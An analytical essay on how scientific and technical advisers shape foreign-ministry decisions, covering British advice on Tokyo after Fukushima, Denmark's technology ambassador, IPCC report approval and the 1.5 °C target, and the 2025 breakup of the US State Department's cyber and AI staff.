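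A slide Beddington (2011) showed in May does list the Foreign Office among the group's members, so the ministry probably joined later meetings. The slide also names Grimes, but as an independent member, because he became the Foreign Office's adviser only two years later. Clary told Le Guillou that many departmental advisers sat on the group and praised how quickly it had come together over Fukushima, but he did not claim to have shaped its advice.

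In what they called a reasonable worst case, the scientists assumed that the cooling would fail, pressure would burst a reactor vessel, and the molten core would react with the concrete below and throw radioactive material up to 500 metres into the air. They also assumed that wind would carry the material towards Tokyo and rain would bring it down there. Even so, they expected very little to reach the city, and thought people could protect themselves by staying indoors while the plume passed. They noted that the authorities had used a 30 km zone after the much worse Chernobyl accident, and that no evidence suggested a larger one would have significantly reduced the harm from direct exposure. They agreed unanimously that British citizens did not need to leave Tokyo.

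The Cabinet Office then asked for a more extreme scenario, according to *The "Nuclear Sideshow"* (2011), a report in BCCJ Acumen, the magazine of the British Chamber of Commerce in Japan. The group considered releases from three reactors and from the ponds holding used fuel, and reached the same conclusion.

The group had poor information. On 13 March it was relying on international organisations and websites, and had received nothing directly from the Japanese authorities. Beddington sounded more certain in Tokyo that May. He said that the first worst case had shown "absolutely no possibility of radioactivity on the streets of Tokyo", whereas according to the minutes a very limited amount might have reached the city.

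The embassy's travel advice did not follow the scientists exactly. On 17 March it told British citizens in Tokyo to "consider leaving". David Warren, the ambassador, recalls the change in *The Japanese Tsunami* (2019) as a precaution while concern about the plant was growing. The embassy also handed out iodine tablets and arranged flights to Hong Kong, which did not fill up. A day later Beddington told callers that the advice had changed because of disruption to transport and supplies, not radiation, according to notes published as Tozen Union's *18 March, 1600hrs, British Embassy Briefing*. But he had opened the same briefing by giving the danger from the fuel ponds as a reason for the change. It seems that the scientists estimated the risk and the diplomats decided how cautious to be. This is a sensible division of work, although the public explanation made it unclear.

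Beddington took part in four telephone conferences with embassy staff and British residents, according to the government's *Sir John Beddington honoured by the Emperor of Japan* (2014). The embassy published the transcripts, and many Japanese people read them. In *Calm Words from London* (2011), Hosoya, a historian of British diplomacy, thought they were probably more useful to many readers than the Japanese government's statements, which did not explain the worst case in such detail. Hosoya gave much of the credit to the emergency system that Britain had built since 2001, including a secretariat with more than 100 staff.

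This is one of the clearest cases in which scientists probably determined a government's position, the third of the four levels of evidence. Ministers asked a specific question, and the minutes contain the answer they acted on. Japan's government also credits the scientists in *Japanese Government honours Sir David Alexander Warren KCMG*, published by its embassy in the UK. France judged the risk to Tokyo differently, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *The Japanese earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident* (2011). Without the scientists, Britain might still have kept its embassy open to avoid offending an ally during a disaster, but ministers would have found that decision much harder to defend.

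### A larger job with less technology in it

In 2020 the Foreign Office merged with Britain's aid ministry, which funded a lot of research, to form the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), and the adviser's job became much bigger. The FCDO's recruitment pack, *Chief Scientific Adviser* (2024), describes a post with more than 270 staff, about £1.1 billion of research money from the aid budget and a seat on the Management Board, the ministry's most senior board below ministers. The ministry offered a salary of £110,000 to £120,000 and a three-year term. It allowed secondment, and asked for at least four days a week so that the adviser could keep working at a university.

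So the British adviser no longer lacks staff, but much of the team's work is commissioning research for poorer countries. The pack named health and climate change as areas of particular interest and listed an understanding of emerging technology as only "desirable". The last two advisers came on secondment from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. Charlotte Watts served from September 2020 to March 2025, according to her official biography, *Professor Charlotte Watts CMG FMedSci*. Her successor, the epidemiologist John Edmunds, has held the post since July 2025, according to the FCDO.

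After the merger, Carole Mundell, who had been the Foreign Office's adviser, became its Chief International Science Envoy and took over emerging technology from the adviser's post. The envoy led the ministry's thinking on emerging technologies and championed the attaché network, according to FCDO's *Chief International Science Envoy*. The government's main technical expertise on frontier AI is outside the ministry, at the UK AI Security Institute. On AI, the adviser is therefore in much the same position as Clary was, with good contacts but little in-house expertise.

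### Denmark's ambassador to technology companies

When the Danish foreign minister, Anders Samuelsen, announced the post of technology ambassador in January 2017, he said that companies such as Google, Apple and Microsoft "affect Denmark just as much as entire countries". That May he gave the post to Casper Klynge, a career diplomat who was then ambassador to Indonesia, according to The Local's *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role* (2017). So Denmark chose a generalist who knew how to represent a government but would have to learn the technology on the job.

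Klynge's mandate was to improve dialogue between governments and technology companies on almost everything they did, including AI, data, privacy, regulation and cyber security. He had offices in Silicon Valley, Copenhagen and Beijing, according to the security company Bitdefender. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Meet the Ambassador* now mentions only Silicon Valley and Copenhagen. In *Diplomacy in the Digital Age*, an article about the initiative, Klynge, Ekman and Waedegaard (2020) argued that fast-moving technology and powerful companies had created a "diplomatic deficit", because traditional diplomatic services were struggling to keep up.

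The companies conceded little. The harshest assessment, the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS) policy brief *Denmark's 'techplomacy' efforts should confront inequalities*, concluded that the companies did not want diplomatic relations with Denmark and that the lack of access to their leaders had damaged the whole effort. It credited the first phase with no concessions. By convention, a state that agrees to receive an ambassador has to deal with that ambassador, but a company has no such duty. Companies will make time for governments that can regulate them or that buy a lot from them, and Denmark is a small country that does much of its regulating through the European Union.

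The institute also thought that Denmark had set far too broad a range of aims and had mixed political pressure with promoting Danish business. An ambassador who is asking a company to invest is in a weak position to criticise it. In early 2021 the ministry adopted a new three-year strategy that was more critical of the companies. The institute wanted the ambassador to concentrate on inequality, but its account of the access problem does not depend on that policy preference.

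Verdict, a technology news site, was more positive. It thought Denmark had played a larger part in discussions about regulating big companies than its size would suggest. It also found that the number and value of Danish deals in technology, media and telecoms grew between 2017 and 2020, but accepted that it was hard to show the ambassador had caused this. Technology investment was growing in many countries in those years.

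### From ambassador to Microsoft

Klynge left the post in March 2020, after about two and a half years, and became a vice president at Microsoft the same month, according to The Org's *Casper Klynge*. He ran the company's European government affairs, with a team in Brussels and national capitals that dealt with EU institutions, NATO and European governments. He reported to Microsoft's president, according to the OECD's *Casper Klynge*. Four months after joining, he wrote about the move in *New crew, (almost) same mission* on the company's website.

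Klynge already knew how European governments work, and he had learned how technology companies think about governments. When he left, the ministry lost that combination of knowledge, and one of the companies it had sent him to deal with gained it. He might have moved to another posting soon anyway, as Danish diplomats do, but then the ministry could still have asked him for advice. He was not an engineer, the kind of employee governments usually worry about losing to better-paid jobs at companies, although he took an executive course at Stanford while he was ambassador.

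Nothing suggests that Klynge treated Microsoft gently while he was ambassador. But any government that posts someone to an industry has to consider that the person may want to work there next. The problem would be worse with frontier AI, where only a few companies lead and an envoy would have to deal with nearly all of them.

Denmark took about five months to name Klynge's successor. In August 2020 it chose Anne Marie Engtoft, a 33-year-old from the World Economic Forum (Wenande, 2020, *Denmark to get new tech ambassador*). She was an outsider whose previous work had been on new technology.

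### Envoys for AI

Klynge expected other countries to copy the post, though he met scepticism at first, according to The National's *How Casper Klynge is reinventing diplomacy as the world's first tech ambassador*. Some did. France named an ambassador for digital affairs within months, according to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The #DigitalDiplomacy Podcast*, and the United States later appointed an ambassador for cyberspace to run a bureau.

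In 2026 South Africa appointed Mariéme Jamme, who founded an organisation that teaches women and girls to code, as special envoy for technology and AI. ITWeb's *SA appoints special envoy for AI and tech* (2026) describes the post as honorary and non-executive. She is to represent the country abroad on technology diplomacy and responsible AI governance, and to meet governments, investors and companies. The Department of Women, Youth and Persons with Disabilities announced the appointment, and its minister praised her experience in digital skills. ITWeb mentions no staff and no role in the foreign ministry.

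An envoy like this can get meetings and draw attention to her country's priorities. It is less clear how she would affect a negotiating position, because she appears to have no formal part in drafting or clearing one.

### A network of advisers

A lone adviser can also learn from advisers in other countries. In February 2016 the US Secretary of State's science adviser invited his counterparts from Britain, Japan and New Zealand to Washington, along with diplomats from twelve other countries. They formed what is now the Foreign Ministries Science and Technology Advice Network. *A Global Network of Science and Technology Advice in Foreign Ministries* (Berkman, 2017) counts seven ministries with science advisers by 2017. The United States created its post in 2000, Britain in 2009, New Zealand in 2010 and Japan in 2015, and Senegal, Oman and Poland followed in 2016 and 2017.

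The network has grown since. According to INGSA, the international association of government science advisers, it remains an informal group that people join by invitation to exchange practices and results. Its four aims all concern scientific advice in general: to raise awareness of it, share lessons about it, strengthen it, and coordinate the members' activities. The network is not an epistemic community, because the advisers come from unrelated fields and, unlike the seismologists who prepared the test ban, have no joint technical task.

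The network could still provide useful contacts. The Embassy of Japan in the UK's *Foreign Minister's Commendation* reports that after Grimes became the Foreign Office's adviser, he worked on scientific relations between the two countries with Teruo Kishi, who held the same post in Japan, and that they published a joint paper on science diplomacy in 2018. Japan's foreign ministry had no such adviser for Beddington's group to call in March 2011, when the group was short of information from Tokyo. But a better contact might not have helped much, because Japanese officials were also struggling to find out what was happening at the plant.

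### Access and succession

The British adviser now has about as much formal access as a scientist in a foreign ministry could expect, but ministers still decide. Watts, who left the post in March 2025, told MPs that July that Britain had cut aid from 0.7 to 0.5 per cent and then to 0.3 per cent, and that the cuts to research had broken relationships abroad (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Science diplomacy*, 2025). "The changes have undermined our credibility," she said. The cuts affected the adviser's own budget, which a seat on the Management Board was not enough to protect. Watts was not a neutral witness, since she was by then an executive at Wellcome, a foundation that funds health research and had made the same complaint to the committee, but she had seen the effects from inside the ministry.

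Depending on one person also leaves gaps. The FCDO advertised for Watts's successor in the autumn of 2024 and planned interviews for January, but Edmunds started about four months after she left. Denmark had a similar delay, and the American post was empty for longer. Britain's large directorate could at least keep working in the meantime, but when Klynge left, many of his industry contacts probably went with him.

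That protection depends on the directorate keeping its staff. Between June and August 2026, 375 civil servants left the FCDO under a restructuring, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026). He did not say how many of them were scientists.

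## Climate talks: scientists outside the foreign ministry

Foreign ministries have had less need for their own scientists on climate change because governments had a separate body to assess the science before they began to negotiate. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its members are governments, but researchers from universities, institutes and public agencies write its reports, which assess published studies. Negotiations take place separately, under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), whose members meet at a conference, or COP, almost every year.

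The IPCC can bypass foreign ministries. It invites each government through a designated official, or "focal point", and writes to the foreign ministry only if the country has not designated one, as an IPCC (2021) invitation shows. Britain's focal point from 1995 to 2016 was David Warrilow, a climate science official in its environment and energy departments. De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that other delegates come from weather services or foreign ministries, so their comments can be scientific or political.

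### Line-by-line approval

The IPCC has three working groups, on the physical science, on the effects of climate change and on ways to cut emissions. Each writes a report of more than 1,000 pages and a summary for policymakers of about 30. The IPCC (2024) distinguishes three kinds of endorsement by governments:

- They approve each summary by discussing it line by line with the authors until they agree.
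- They adopt the synthesis report, which combines the three groups' findings, section by section, although its summary also needs line-by-line approval.
- They accept the full reports without discussing individual lines. The authors may then make only minor edits and changes that bring the full report into line with the summary.

Governments can influence the summary before the approval session by agreeing the outline, nominating authors and commenting on drafts. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes the session itself, which usually lasts about five days. The chair projects a passage on a screen, delegates propose changes, and the authors say from the podium whether each change fits the underlying report. If a few governments still object, they meet the authors in a corridor or at the back of the hall. If many do, the chair sets up a formal contact group under two delegates,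 one from a developed and one from a developing country. Any wording they agree on goes back to the full session, where delegates can reopen it.

When governments cannot agree on a passage, they can record the dissent or delete the text. Countries do not like being named as the only objector. In Madrid in 1995, the Saudi delegate, Mohammad Al Sabban, objected to a sentence that others had agreed on in a contact group his delegation had not attended. He told the lead author, Ben Santer, that an author's job was to serve governments, "not to have an independent opinion". Saudi Arabia gave way when it was about to appear alone in a footnote. Authors also have some leverage. De Pryck recounts that a paragraph on climate justice in the 2014 synthesis report was close to being deleted until the authors threatened to resign.

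Governments can lengthen a summary as well as cut it. The 2022 summary on cutting emissions grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval, and Hughes suspects that some governments wanted to make it harder to use. The 2023 session on the synthesis report finished 49 hours late, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on such meetings. The delay raised concerns about who had been able to stay.

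### What approval is worth in a negotiation

In 2009 the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, told a UN climate summit that governments had approved the panel's report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". A delegate who disputes a finding at a COP can expect someone to point out that their own government agreed to the sentence. This saves negotiators from arguing about the basic science every year. Few foreign ministries could produce an assessment with this standing, because other governments would suspect it of serving national interests.

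But governments know how others will use the summary, so they are reluctant to approve statements that could weaken their position. This was clearest in 2014, when they were also preparing the Paris Agreement. The report on cutting emissions had grouped countries by income to show whose emissions were growing. Many developed countries wanted this kind of grouping because it weakened the old division between developed countries, which had to cut emissions first, and everyone else, but some developing countries with fast-growing emissions did not. A contact group failed to agree after three days, and governments deleted four figures and all the related paragraphs. The scientists published the figures in the journal *Science*, without any government's endorsement.

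Approval therefore tends to give the most authority to the findings that governments dispute least. Findings outside the summary can still influence negotiations. A box in the full 2007 report proposed how much developed and developing countries should each cut, and negotiators at the Bali COP that year used it as a starting point but eventually rejected its numbers.

Approving a report also does not commit a government to act on it. In 2018 the United States approved a special report on 1.5 °C of warming, but had the minutes record that its approval was not an endorsement of all the findings. At the COP two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to "welcome" the report. Governments also disagree about when reports should be finished. In late 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), they again failed to set a timetable for the next ones.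 Many wanted them ready for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to examine the drafts.

### Who sits in the delegations

The best figures on delegations come from Hughes and cover the IPCC's sessions, not the COPs. She looked at five of the six sessions that approved synthesis reports between 1990 and 2023. On average, 111 governments attended, with 2.5 delegates each. Of the 177 countries that came at least once, 104 had only one delegate, who could not follow two contact groups at the same time. Between 2014 and 2016, an average of 75 developing countries attended IPCC meetings, compared with 134 at COPs.

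Larger delegations did not always intervene more often. Japan sent 15 people on average and India 2.8, but India intervened far more often when governments approved the three working group reports of 2021–22. The European Union and its members made 24 per cent of the recorded interventions, India 15 per cent, Saudi Arabia 11 per cent and the United States 9 per cent. Interventions are a crude measure of influence, since a delegate can intervene often without changing the outcome.

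Hughes did not record how many delegates were scientists or which ministry led each delegation, so her figures cannot test whether either predicts a country's position. Her case studies suggest that expertise affects how well a delegation argues more than what it argues for. Warrilow and Al Sabban both served for decades, knew the procedure thoroughly and also negotiated under the UNFCCC. Warrilow was known for helping to improve the text and Al Sabban, who advised the Saudi petroleum minister, for obstructing it. By 2021 Saudi Arabia had replaced Al Sabban's all-male team with a younger one, mostly women, led by Malak Al Nory. The new team stopped questioning whether humans were causing climate change, but Saudi Arabia still had an interest in selling oil, and the team tried to soften references to phasing out fossil fuels.

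Hughes notes that governments may also give long-serving delegates less detailed instructions because they trust them to judge a proposal on the spot. A successor inherits some of this standing but has to rebuild the contacts.

### The island states and 1.5 °C

The most ambitious goal in the Paris Agreement, limiting warming to 1.5 °C, came from countries with very few scientists in government. The EU had adopted a limit of 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures in 1996, and most large countries were using it by the late 2000s. In 2008 the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) was considering whether to ask for a stricter limit. According to Webster's *A brief history of the 1.5C target*, it commissioned the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, in Germany, to study how 2 °C of warming would affect its members. Tuvalu's former negotiator said the result would clearly be disaster,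 and Tuvalu decided to support a limit well below 1.5 °C.

This is good evidence for the third of the four levels, a change in a government's position, although the islands already had strong reasons to want a low limit. The study seems to have helped them move from a general fear to a specific number that they could put into a draft.

At the Copenhagen COP in 2009, China and India did not support the 1.5 °C limit, and by one account Chinese delegates asked for its removal in the final hours. The resulting accord set 2 °C as the goal and promised only to consider 1.5 °C. A year later in Cancún, governments agreed to review whether the 2 °C limit was strict enough, which gave the islands a formal process in which to make their case.

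Small island states continued to rely on outsiders. Bill Hare of Climate Analytics, a research institute based in Berlin, was science adviser to St Lucia's environment minister, James Fletcher. The European Commission, Australia, Norway, Sweden and Finland paid for a programme to strengthen the voice of the states' alliance, AOSIS, in the talks, according to UNDP, the UN development agency that worked with them. The practice has since spread to the IPCC. When St Kitts and Nevis first attended the approval of a synthesis report, in 2023, three of its four registered delegates were from Climate Analytics.

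A small state can acquire real expertise quickly this way. It also depends on donors and on an institute with views of its own.

### The expert dialogue of 2013–2015

As part of the review, governments held a "structured expert dialogue" with scientists between June 2013 and February 2015. The UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015) describes five meetings, open to all governments and observers. Fifty-three experts gave 60 presentations, and another 20 took part in the discussion. Thirty of the experts came from the IPCC. Delegates asked about 260 questions and received more than 330 answers.

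The format let delegates question scientists without having to agree on a text, which is not possible in an IPCC approval session. One of the two co-facilitators, the Swiss scientist Andreas Fischlin, had wanted presentations to take only a third of the 34.5 hours. Fischlin (2016) wrote that they took longer, but that discussion still filled more than half the time and delegates could ask follow-up questions.

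The co-facilitators concluded that governments should treat 2 °C as a "defence line" and stay as far below it as possible, rather than as a "guardrail" up to which everyone would be safe. At 1.5 °C, up to half of coral reefs might survive and sea level might rise by less than a metre. The co-facilitators admitted that the science was less robust for 1.5 °C than for 2 °C. Because researchers had published little on 1.5 °C, the IPCC's experts had to estimate the difference between the two limits with a rough scale of risk levels. The stricter limit would cost more, and in nearly all the available scenarios warming exceeded it for a time before carbon dioxide was removed from the air.

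The experts did not tell governments to choose 1.5 °C. An observer of the dialogue, interviewed in CICERO's *We tend not to take into consideration the needs of developing countries*, said that scientists and politicians came to agree that 2 °C was not safe, but that "The temperature target is our choice." The experts separated scientific and political questions more carefully than the physicists did in the 1958 test-ban talks.

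### Whether the dialogue moved other governments

Some governments resisted the findings as soon as they appeared. In Bonn in June 2015, several warned against picking and choosing from the report, according to Chiew's *2013-2015 review*. Climate Action Network's *1.5*, a campaigners' bulletin, accused Saudi Arabia, supported by Oman and China, of trying to block clear conclusions.

Support for the limit grew quickly at the Paris COP that December. A group of vulnerable countries announced its support for 1.5 °C on the first day, after two years of expert review and diplomatic consultations, according to The Narwhal's *Global Leaders Fight for New 1.5 Degrees Warming Target at COP21* (2015). Halfway through the summit, 114 governments were in favour, according to St Lucia's adviser in Climate Analytics' *Turning up the heat* (2015). The final agreement commits countries to hold warming "well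 below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C.

The treaty's wording is the best sign of the dialogue's influence. Seven months before the treaty, the co-facilitators suggested keeping warming "well below 2 °C", and the treaty uses the same phrase. Others were using similar language, so this does not prove that the negotiators took it from the report, but it makes the second level of evidence plausible.

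The case that the dialogue changed governments' positions is weaker. According to the same Climate Analytics account, more than 100 vulnerable countries were already calling for 1.5 °C by 2009. If so, six years of study and diplomacy added few countries. The large emitters had to change position, and in its telling their negotiators were surprised, even shocked, that the issue had come up. They would not have been surprised if the dialogue had persuaded them. They probably gave way because many small countries had made 1.5 °C a condition of agreeing and the French hosts needed a deal.

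In *Why 1.5C matters*, Fletcher and Hare, the former minister and his adviser, credit both the coalition and the French presidency, but they also stress that the expert dialogue had confirmed their position. Both men have an obvious interest in the story. They describe the limit as legally binding, whereas Cointe and Guillemot (2023) call it aspirational in *A history of the 1.5°C target*. Cointe and Guillemot trace it to political pressure within the talks and argue that the IPCC endorsed it afterwards, in the special report that the Paris conference had requested.

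The dialogue most likely mattered because, after May 2015, it was hard for anyone to say that science had shown 2 °C to be safe, and the islands could cite a UN report in reply. They still defend the 1.5 °C limit. In September 2026, responding to a UN report on exceeding it, AOSIS said in *Countries Cannot Walk Away From 1.5C* (2026) that the limit was "not an arbitrary goal".

### Experts who took government posts: the Mediterranean

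The islands' scientists advised from outside or joined delegations on loan. Peter Haas, whose definition of an epistemic community is the standard one, studied a case in which experts gained positions inside governments. In that case, sixteen countries agreed in 1975 on a Mediterranean Action Plan to reduce pollution of the sea. Costa recounts in *Environmental Cooperation in the Mediterranean* that they later added a convention and protocols on dumping by ships, pollution from land and other matters.

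In *Do regimes matter?* (1989), Haas asked why governments complied with the plan. He tracked individual countries' policies over time and compared them with the influence that ecologists and marine scientists had gained in each administration. He concluded that the plan had empowered these experts, who then turned their governments towards new objectives. Because the experts also cooperated across borders, national policies became more alike. Algeria, for example, went from opposing the plan to supporting it once these experts had a say in its environmental policy.

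A government may appoint ecologists because it has already decided to clean up its coast. Haas's comparison over time partly answers this objection, since a country like Algeria started out hostile. It does not rule out that something else, such as worse pollution or new leadership, led to both the appointments and the policy.

Other critics say that Haas focused on individuals and paid too little attention to economic and political structures, or that he should have asked whether the sea became cleaner. Costa's subtitle is "the Long Distance from Words to Deeds". Haas's concession about state power partly answers the first criticism. The second is fair, but he was explaining government policy, not water quality. In *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, Frantzi and Lovett noted that even if scientists were behind the plan's creation, they may not drive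 how it operates decades later. They set out to test this with the plan's own monitoring data, among other methods.

Balsiger, Cugusi and VanDeveer reassessed the study about 30 years later and found that it was still highly relevant and that researchers had extended the concept well beyond the environment. For foreign ministries, the study's most useful suggestion is that an expert in the ministry that drafts national policy can change the diplomats' instructions without joining the delegation.

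### The closure of the US climate office

The United States did keep climate specialists in its foreign ministry. The State Department's Office of Global Change, part of the department's science bureau, ran US participation in the UN climate talks. In April 2025 the department announced it was closing the office, as AFP's *Trump scraps US office on climate diplomacy* (2025) reported. It also eliminated the separate office of the president's climate envoy, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *State Department Eliminates Office of the Special Presidential Envoy for Climate* (2025). In E&E News's *Rubio eliminates office that oversees climate talks*, a spokesperson said the Office of Global Change was "unnecessary" because the president did not want to take part in such agreements.

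The department dismissed the negotiators in July. Baird Maritime's *US State Department guts activist-captured climate office, revamps energy bureau* reported that they had also represented the United States in the UN bodies for aviation and shipping, so the closure affected talks that the government had not left. The office was part of the science bureau, but the bureau's legal mandate did not protect it from closure.

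The United States then began leaving the institutions themselves. Its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, and its exit from the UNFCCC is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). In January 2026, the White House also listed the IPCC among 66 international organisations that the country would leave.

The US government sent no official delegation to COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Members of Congress, state governors and former officials went anyway and promised that the United States would return to the Paris Agreement (Volcovici 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). A future president could rejoin within weeks, as Joe Biden did in 2021. Rebuilding a negotiating team would take much longer, particularly if the people who knew the history of each clause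 had found other jobs.

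## Cyber and AI staff in the US State Department, 2011–2026

The reorganisation that closed the US climate office in 2025 also broke up the State Department's cyber bureau and caused the department to lose many of its AI specialists. The cyber staff had been a distinct unit since 2011, and the department had already demoted that unit once.

### From a coordinator to a bureau

In 2011 the department created an Office of the Coordinator for Cyber Issues within the Secretary of State's office. The coordinator led diplomacy on cyber issues and worked with other agencies on them, according to Love-Grayer's *Cyber Diplomacy* (2025), testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO. Chris Painter was the top cyber diplomat from 2011 until 2017, when Secretary of State Rex Tillerson moved the office into the department's economic bureau and Painter left.

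The House of Representatives passed a bill to create a stronger unit, and members introduced another version in January 2019 that would have combined work on cyber security, the digital economy and internet freedom. In June 2019 the department proposed a bureau limited to security. It told Congress that its existing work was "not appropriately aligned or resourced", according to Arms Control Today.

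GAO criticised this plan in September 2020 because the department had not consulted the other agencies involved in cyber diplomacy, and again in January 2021 because it had not shown what evidence supported the proposal. Under President Biden the department consulted the agencies and looked for gaps in its own staffing and skills. In April 2022 it reversed the demotion, after about five years, by opening the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which covered much the same subjects as the 2019 bill.

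An ambassador-at-large, whom the Senate had to confirm, ran the new bureau and reported to the Deputy Secretary. The first was Nate Fick, a former cybersecurity executive. In 2023 and 2024, the bureau had a budget of about $24 million a year and 108 positions, roughly half as many as the science bureau had in 2015.

In January 2023, nine months after creating its cyber bureau, the department added an Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology, which worked on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. Its head reported directly to the Secretary. Officials at the cyber bureau told GAO that the two offices overlapped, for example where AI policy met internet governance. GAO also found that the cyber bureau was still struggling to hire staff and to make sure they had the right expertise.

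Fick also aimed to have a trained cyber and digital officer in every embassy by the end of 2024. These officers were ordinary diplomats who took some training and continued to rotate between posts, so they would still have needed specialists in Washington to answer technical questions.

### What the unit changed in negotiations

The best-known UN talks the unit joined concern how states should behave in cyberspace in peacetime. They took place in the Group of Governmental Experts, a small body whose members governments appointed, and the Open-Ended Working Group, which was open to every UN member. According to GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy* (2024), the department worked with both to develop a framework of norms and confidence-building measures. The framework, which is not legally binding, includes a norm that a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure.

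The unit's rank seems to have made little difference to this work. The expert group agreed on the main norms in 2015, when the coordinator worked in the Secretary's office. Both groups endorsed the framework in 2021, after the demotion and before the new bureau existed. The working group adopted its final report on 11 July 2025, the day the department dismissed some of its cyber staff. American specialists may still have mattered a great deal, since some worked on the subject throughout. But it is hard to tell which wording came from them, so the evidence supports only the first of the four levels, that experts were present.

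The other UN example is the cybercrime treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Although the cyber bureau existed for most of the negotiation, the department's bureau for narcotics and law enforcement led the American side, together with experts in cybercrime policy, technology and law enforcement from other agencies. Love-Grayer describes this as an effort to influence the talks but does not name a provision that changed as a result. The arrangement may make sense, since prosecutors and police probably know more than network specialists about sharing evidence across borders. It also shows that a specialist unit will not necessarily lead negotiations on its own subject.

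Many of the cyber bureau's other successes were with governments that already largely agreed with the United States. It worked with Denmark on a pledge to use technology to support democracy, and governments, companies and civil society organisations from over 100 countries joined it. It also worked with the European Commission on shared principles for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. State Department officials told GAO that having an ambassador gave them access to more senior foreign officials, and that the bureau improved technical literacy within the department. The officials were describing their own reorganisation, and neither benefit shows that another government changed its position.

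The bureau's clearest achievement may have been its practical help to partner countries. It set up a scheme that could send them experts within two days of a cyberattack, according to CyberScoop's *By gutting its cyber staff, State Department ignores congressional directives*, an opinion article that strongly opposed the 2025 cuts.

### The layoffs of July 2025

In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the department would close 132 offices and cut about 15 per cent of its domestic staff. The cyber bureau, which Fick had left in January, would move from the Deputy Secretary to the under secretary for economic affairs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg*. A federal court blocked the layoffs, but the Supreme Court lifted the block in early July.

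On Friday 11 July the department dismissed 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers based in the United States, according to a staff notice quoted in FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated*, which put the total affected by the restructuring at nearly 3,000. More than four in five of those dismissed that day were civil servants, the group that has included most of the department's technical specialists.

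The department chose whom to lay off by the office they were working in at the time. It said the choices did not reflect performance, and some of the diplomats later won promotions for outstanding work but still lost their jobs, according to Government Executive (2025). The method was particularly hard on specialists. A diplomat who had worked on AI for two years and then moved to a regional desk in June would probably have been safe, while one who had just moved from a regional desk to AI work might not have been. A civil servant who had spent ten years on the same subject in the same office could not have been spared by a recent move.

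The department cut science and technology more deeply than it had indicated to Congress. It closed the Office of Science and Technology Cooperation, which had about 17 civil servants, diplomats and contractors. It had also told lawmakers that it would abolish the technology envoy's office and the post of science and technology adviser, which dated from the 1999 study by the National Research Council. The cyber bureau was supposed to take over the work of all three.

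Most of the experts who could have done that work never reached the bureau. The department dismissed all five civil servants in the envoy's office, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive, citing people familiar with the cuts. Some diplomats stayed for the time being. Nextgov/FCW's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* reported that the specialists the cyber bureau had expected to receive included AI experts and quantum scientists with doctorates. In some cases, staff at the science cooperation office had been handing their work over to colleagues elsewhere, then learned on the Friday that those colleagues were losing their jobs too.

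The cyber bureau itself lost between nine and eleven people, including five of the eight who handled relations with particular countries and regions. An embassy's cyber officer would probably have called such staff. Liesyl Franz, who led the work on international cyber security and had more than 20 years' experience in cyber policy, received notice but had a right of appeal. The department also reassigned the bureau's acting head, Jennifer Bachus, a career diplomat.

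Measured against 108 funded positions, these dismissals come to about a tenth of the bureau, which is less than the word "gutting" suggests. However, other staff had already accepted early retirement or paid offers to resign, and the department divided up most of those who remained:

| Part of the bureau | Its work | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| International Cyberspace Security | Responses to cyberattacks, norms for states | Moved to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats |
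| International Information and Communications Policy | Internet governance, technical standards, digital economy | Stayed in the cyber bureau |
| Strategy, Programs, and Communications | Planning, publicity, foreign cyber aid | Aid team stayed; the rest joined the economic under secretary's staff |
| Coordinator for Digital Freedom | Human rights and freedom online | Effectively closed; many staff joined the public diplomacy under secretary's staff |

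### The department's reasons and its critics

Rubio had said in April that the department's costs were rising while its diplomacy was becoming less effective. After the layoffs, a spokesperson said that many of the closed offices had outdated purposes, had strayed from their original ones or "were simply duplicative". The department said it had designed the cuts to protect its core functions and essential work would continue in other offices.

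The complaint about duplication had some basis. GAO had recorded the overlap between the cyber bureau and the envoy's office. Merry Walker, a diplomat who had worked in the envoy's office, told FedScoop that she had seen the logic of reorganising because some of the science and technology offices did similar work. Duplication can justify merging offices, but the department also dismissed many of the people who were supposed to move into the merged one. It then split the cyber bureau's own work among several senior officials, dividing work the bureau had brought together. Walker was surprised that AI teams lost their jobs while the White House was calling AI a priority and preparing a national plan for it.

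Painter, who had run the unit before its first demotion and was hardly neutral, called the changes "short-sighted and illogical" and predicted turf wars, because security and digital policy depend on each other. But a 2024 GAO report supports his argument for a single office. It found that bringing the cyber work together had helped the department pursue its goals.

Cole Donovan of the Federation of American Scientists, who had worked in the science cooperation office for ten years, saw no rational reason for such deep cuts if the department expected the same workload. He feared that it planned to leave international science agreements. He and his colleagues began an anonymous survey of the people who had lost their jobs, to record what had and had not worked in science diplomacy. Such a survey is an inexpensive way to save some of an office's knowledge, but it cannot preserve the personal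 contacts that, as Donovan pointed out, many small research agreements depend on.

### Law, patronage and reputation

The coordinator's office, created in 2011, and the technology envoy's office, created in 2023, both depended on the Secretary's support. Being part of the Secretary's office gave them immediate access, without having to wait for Congress. A new Secretary under a president of the other party could remove that access just as quickly. The coordinator's office kept its rank for about six years, and the envoy's office lasted two and a half.

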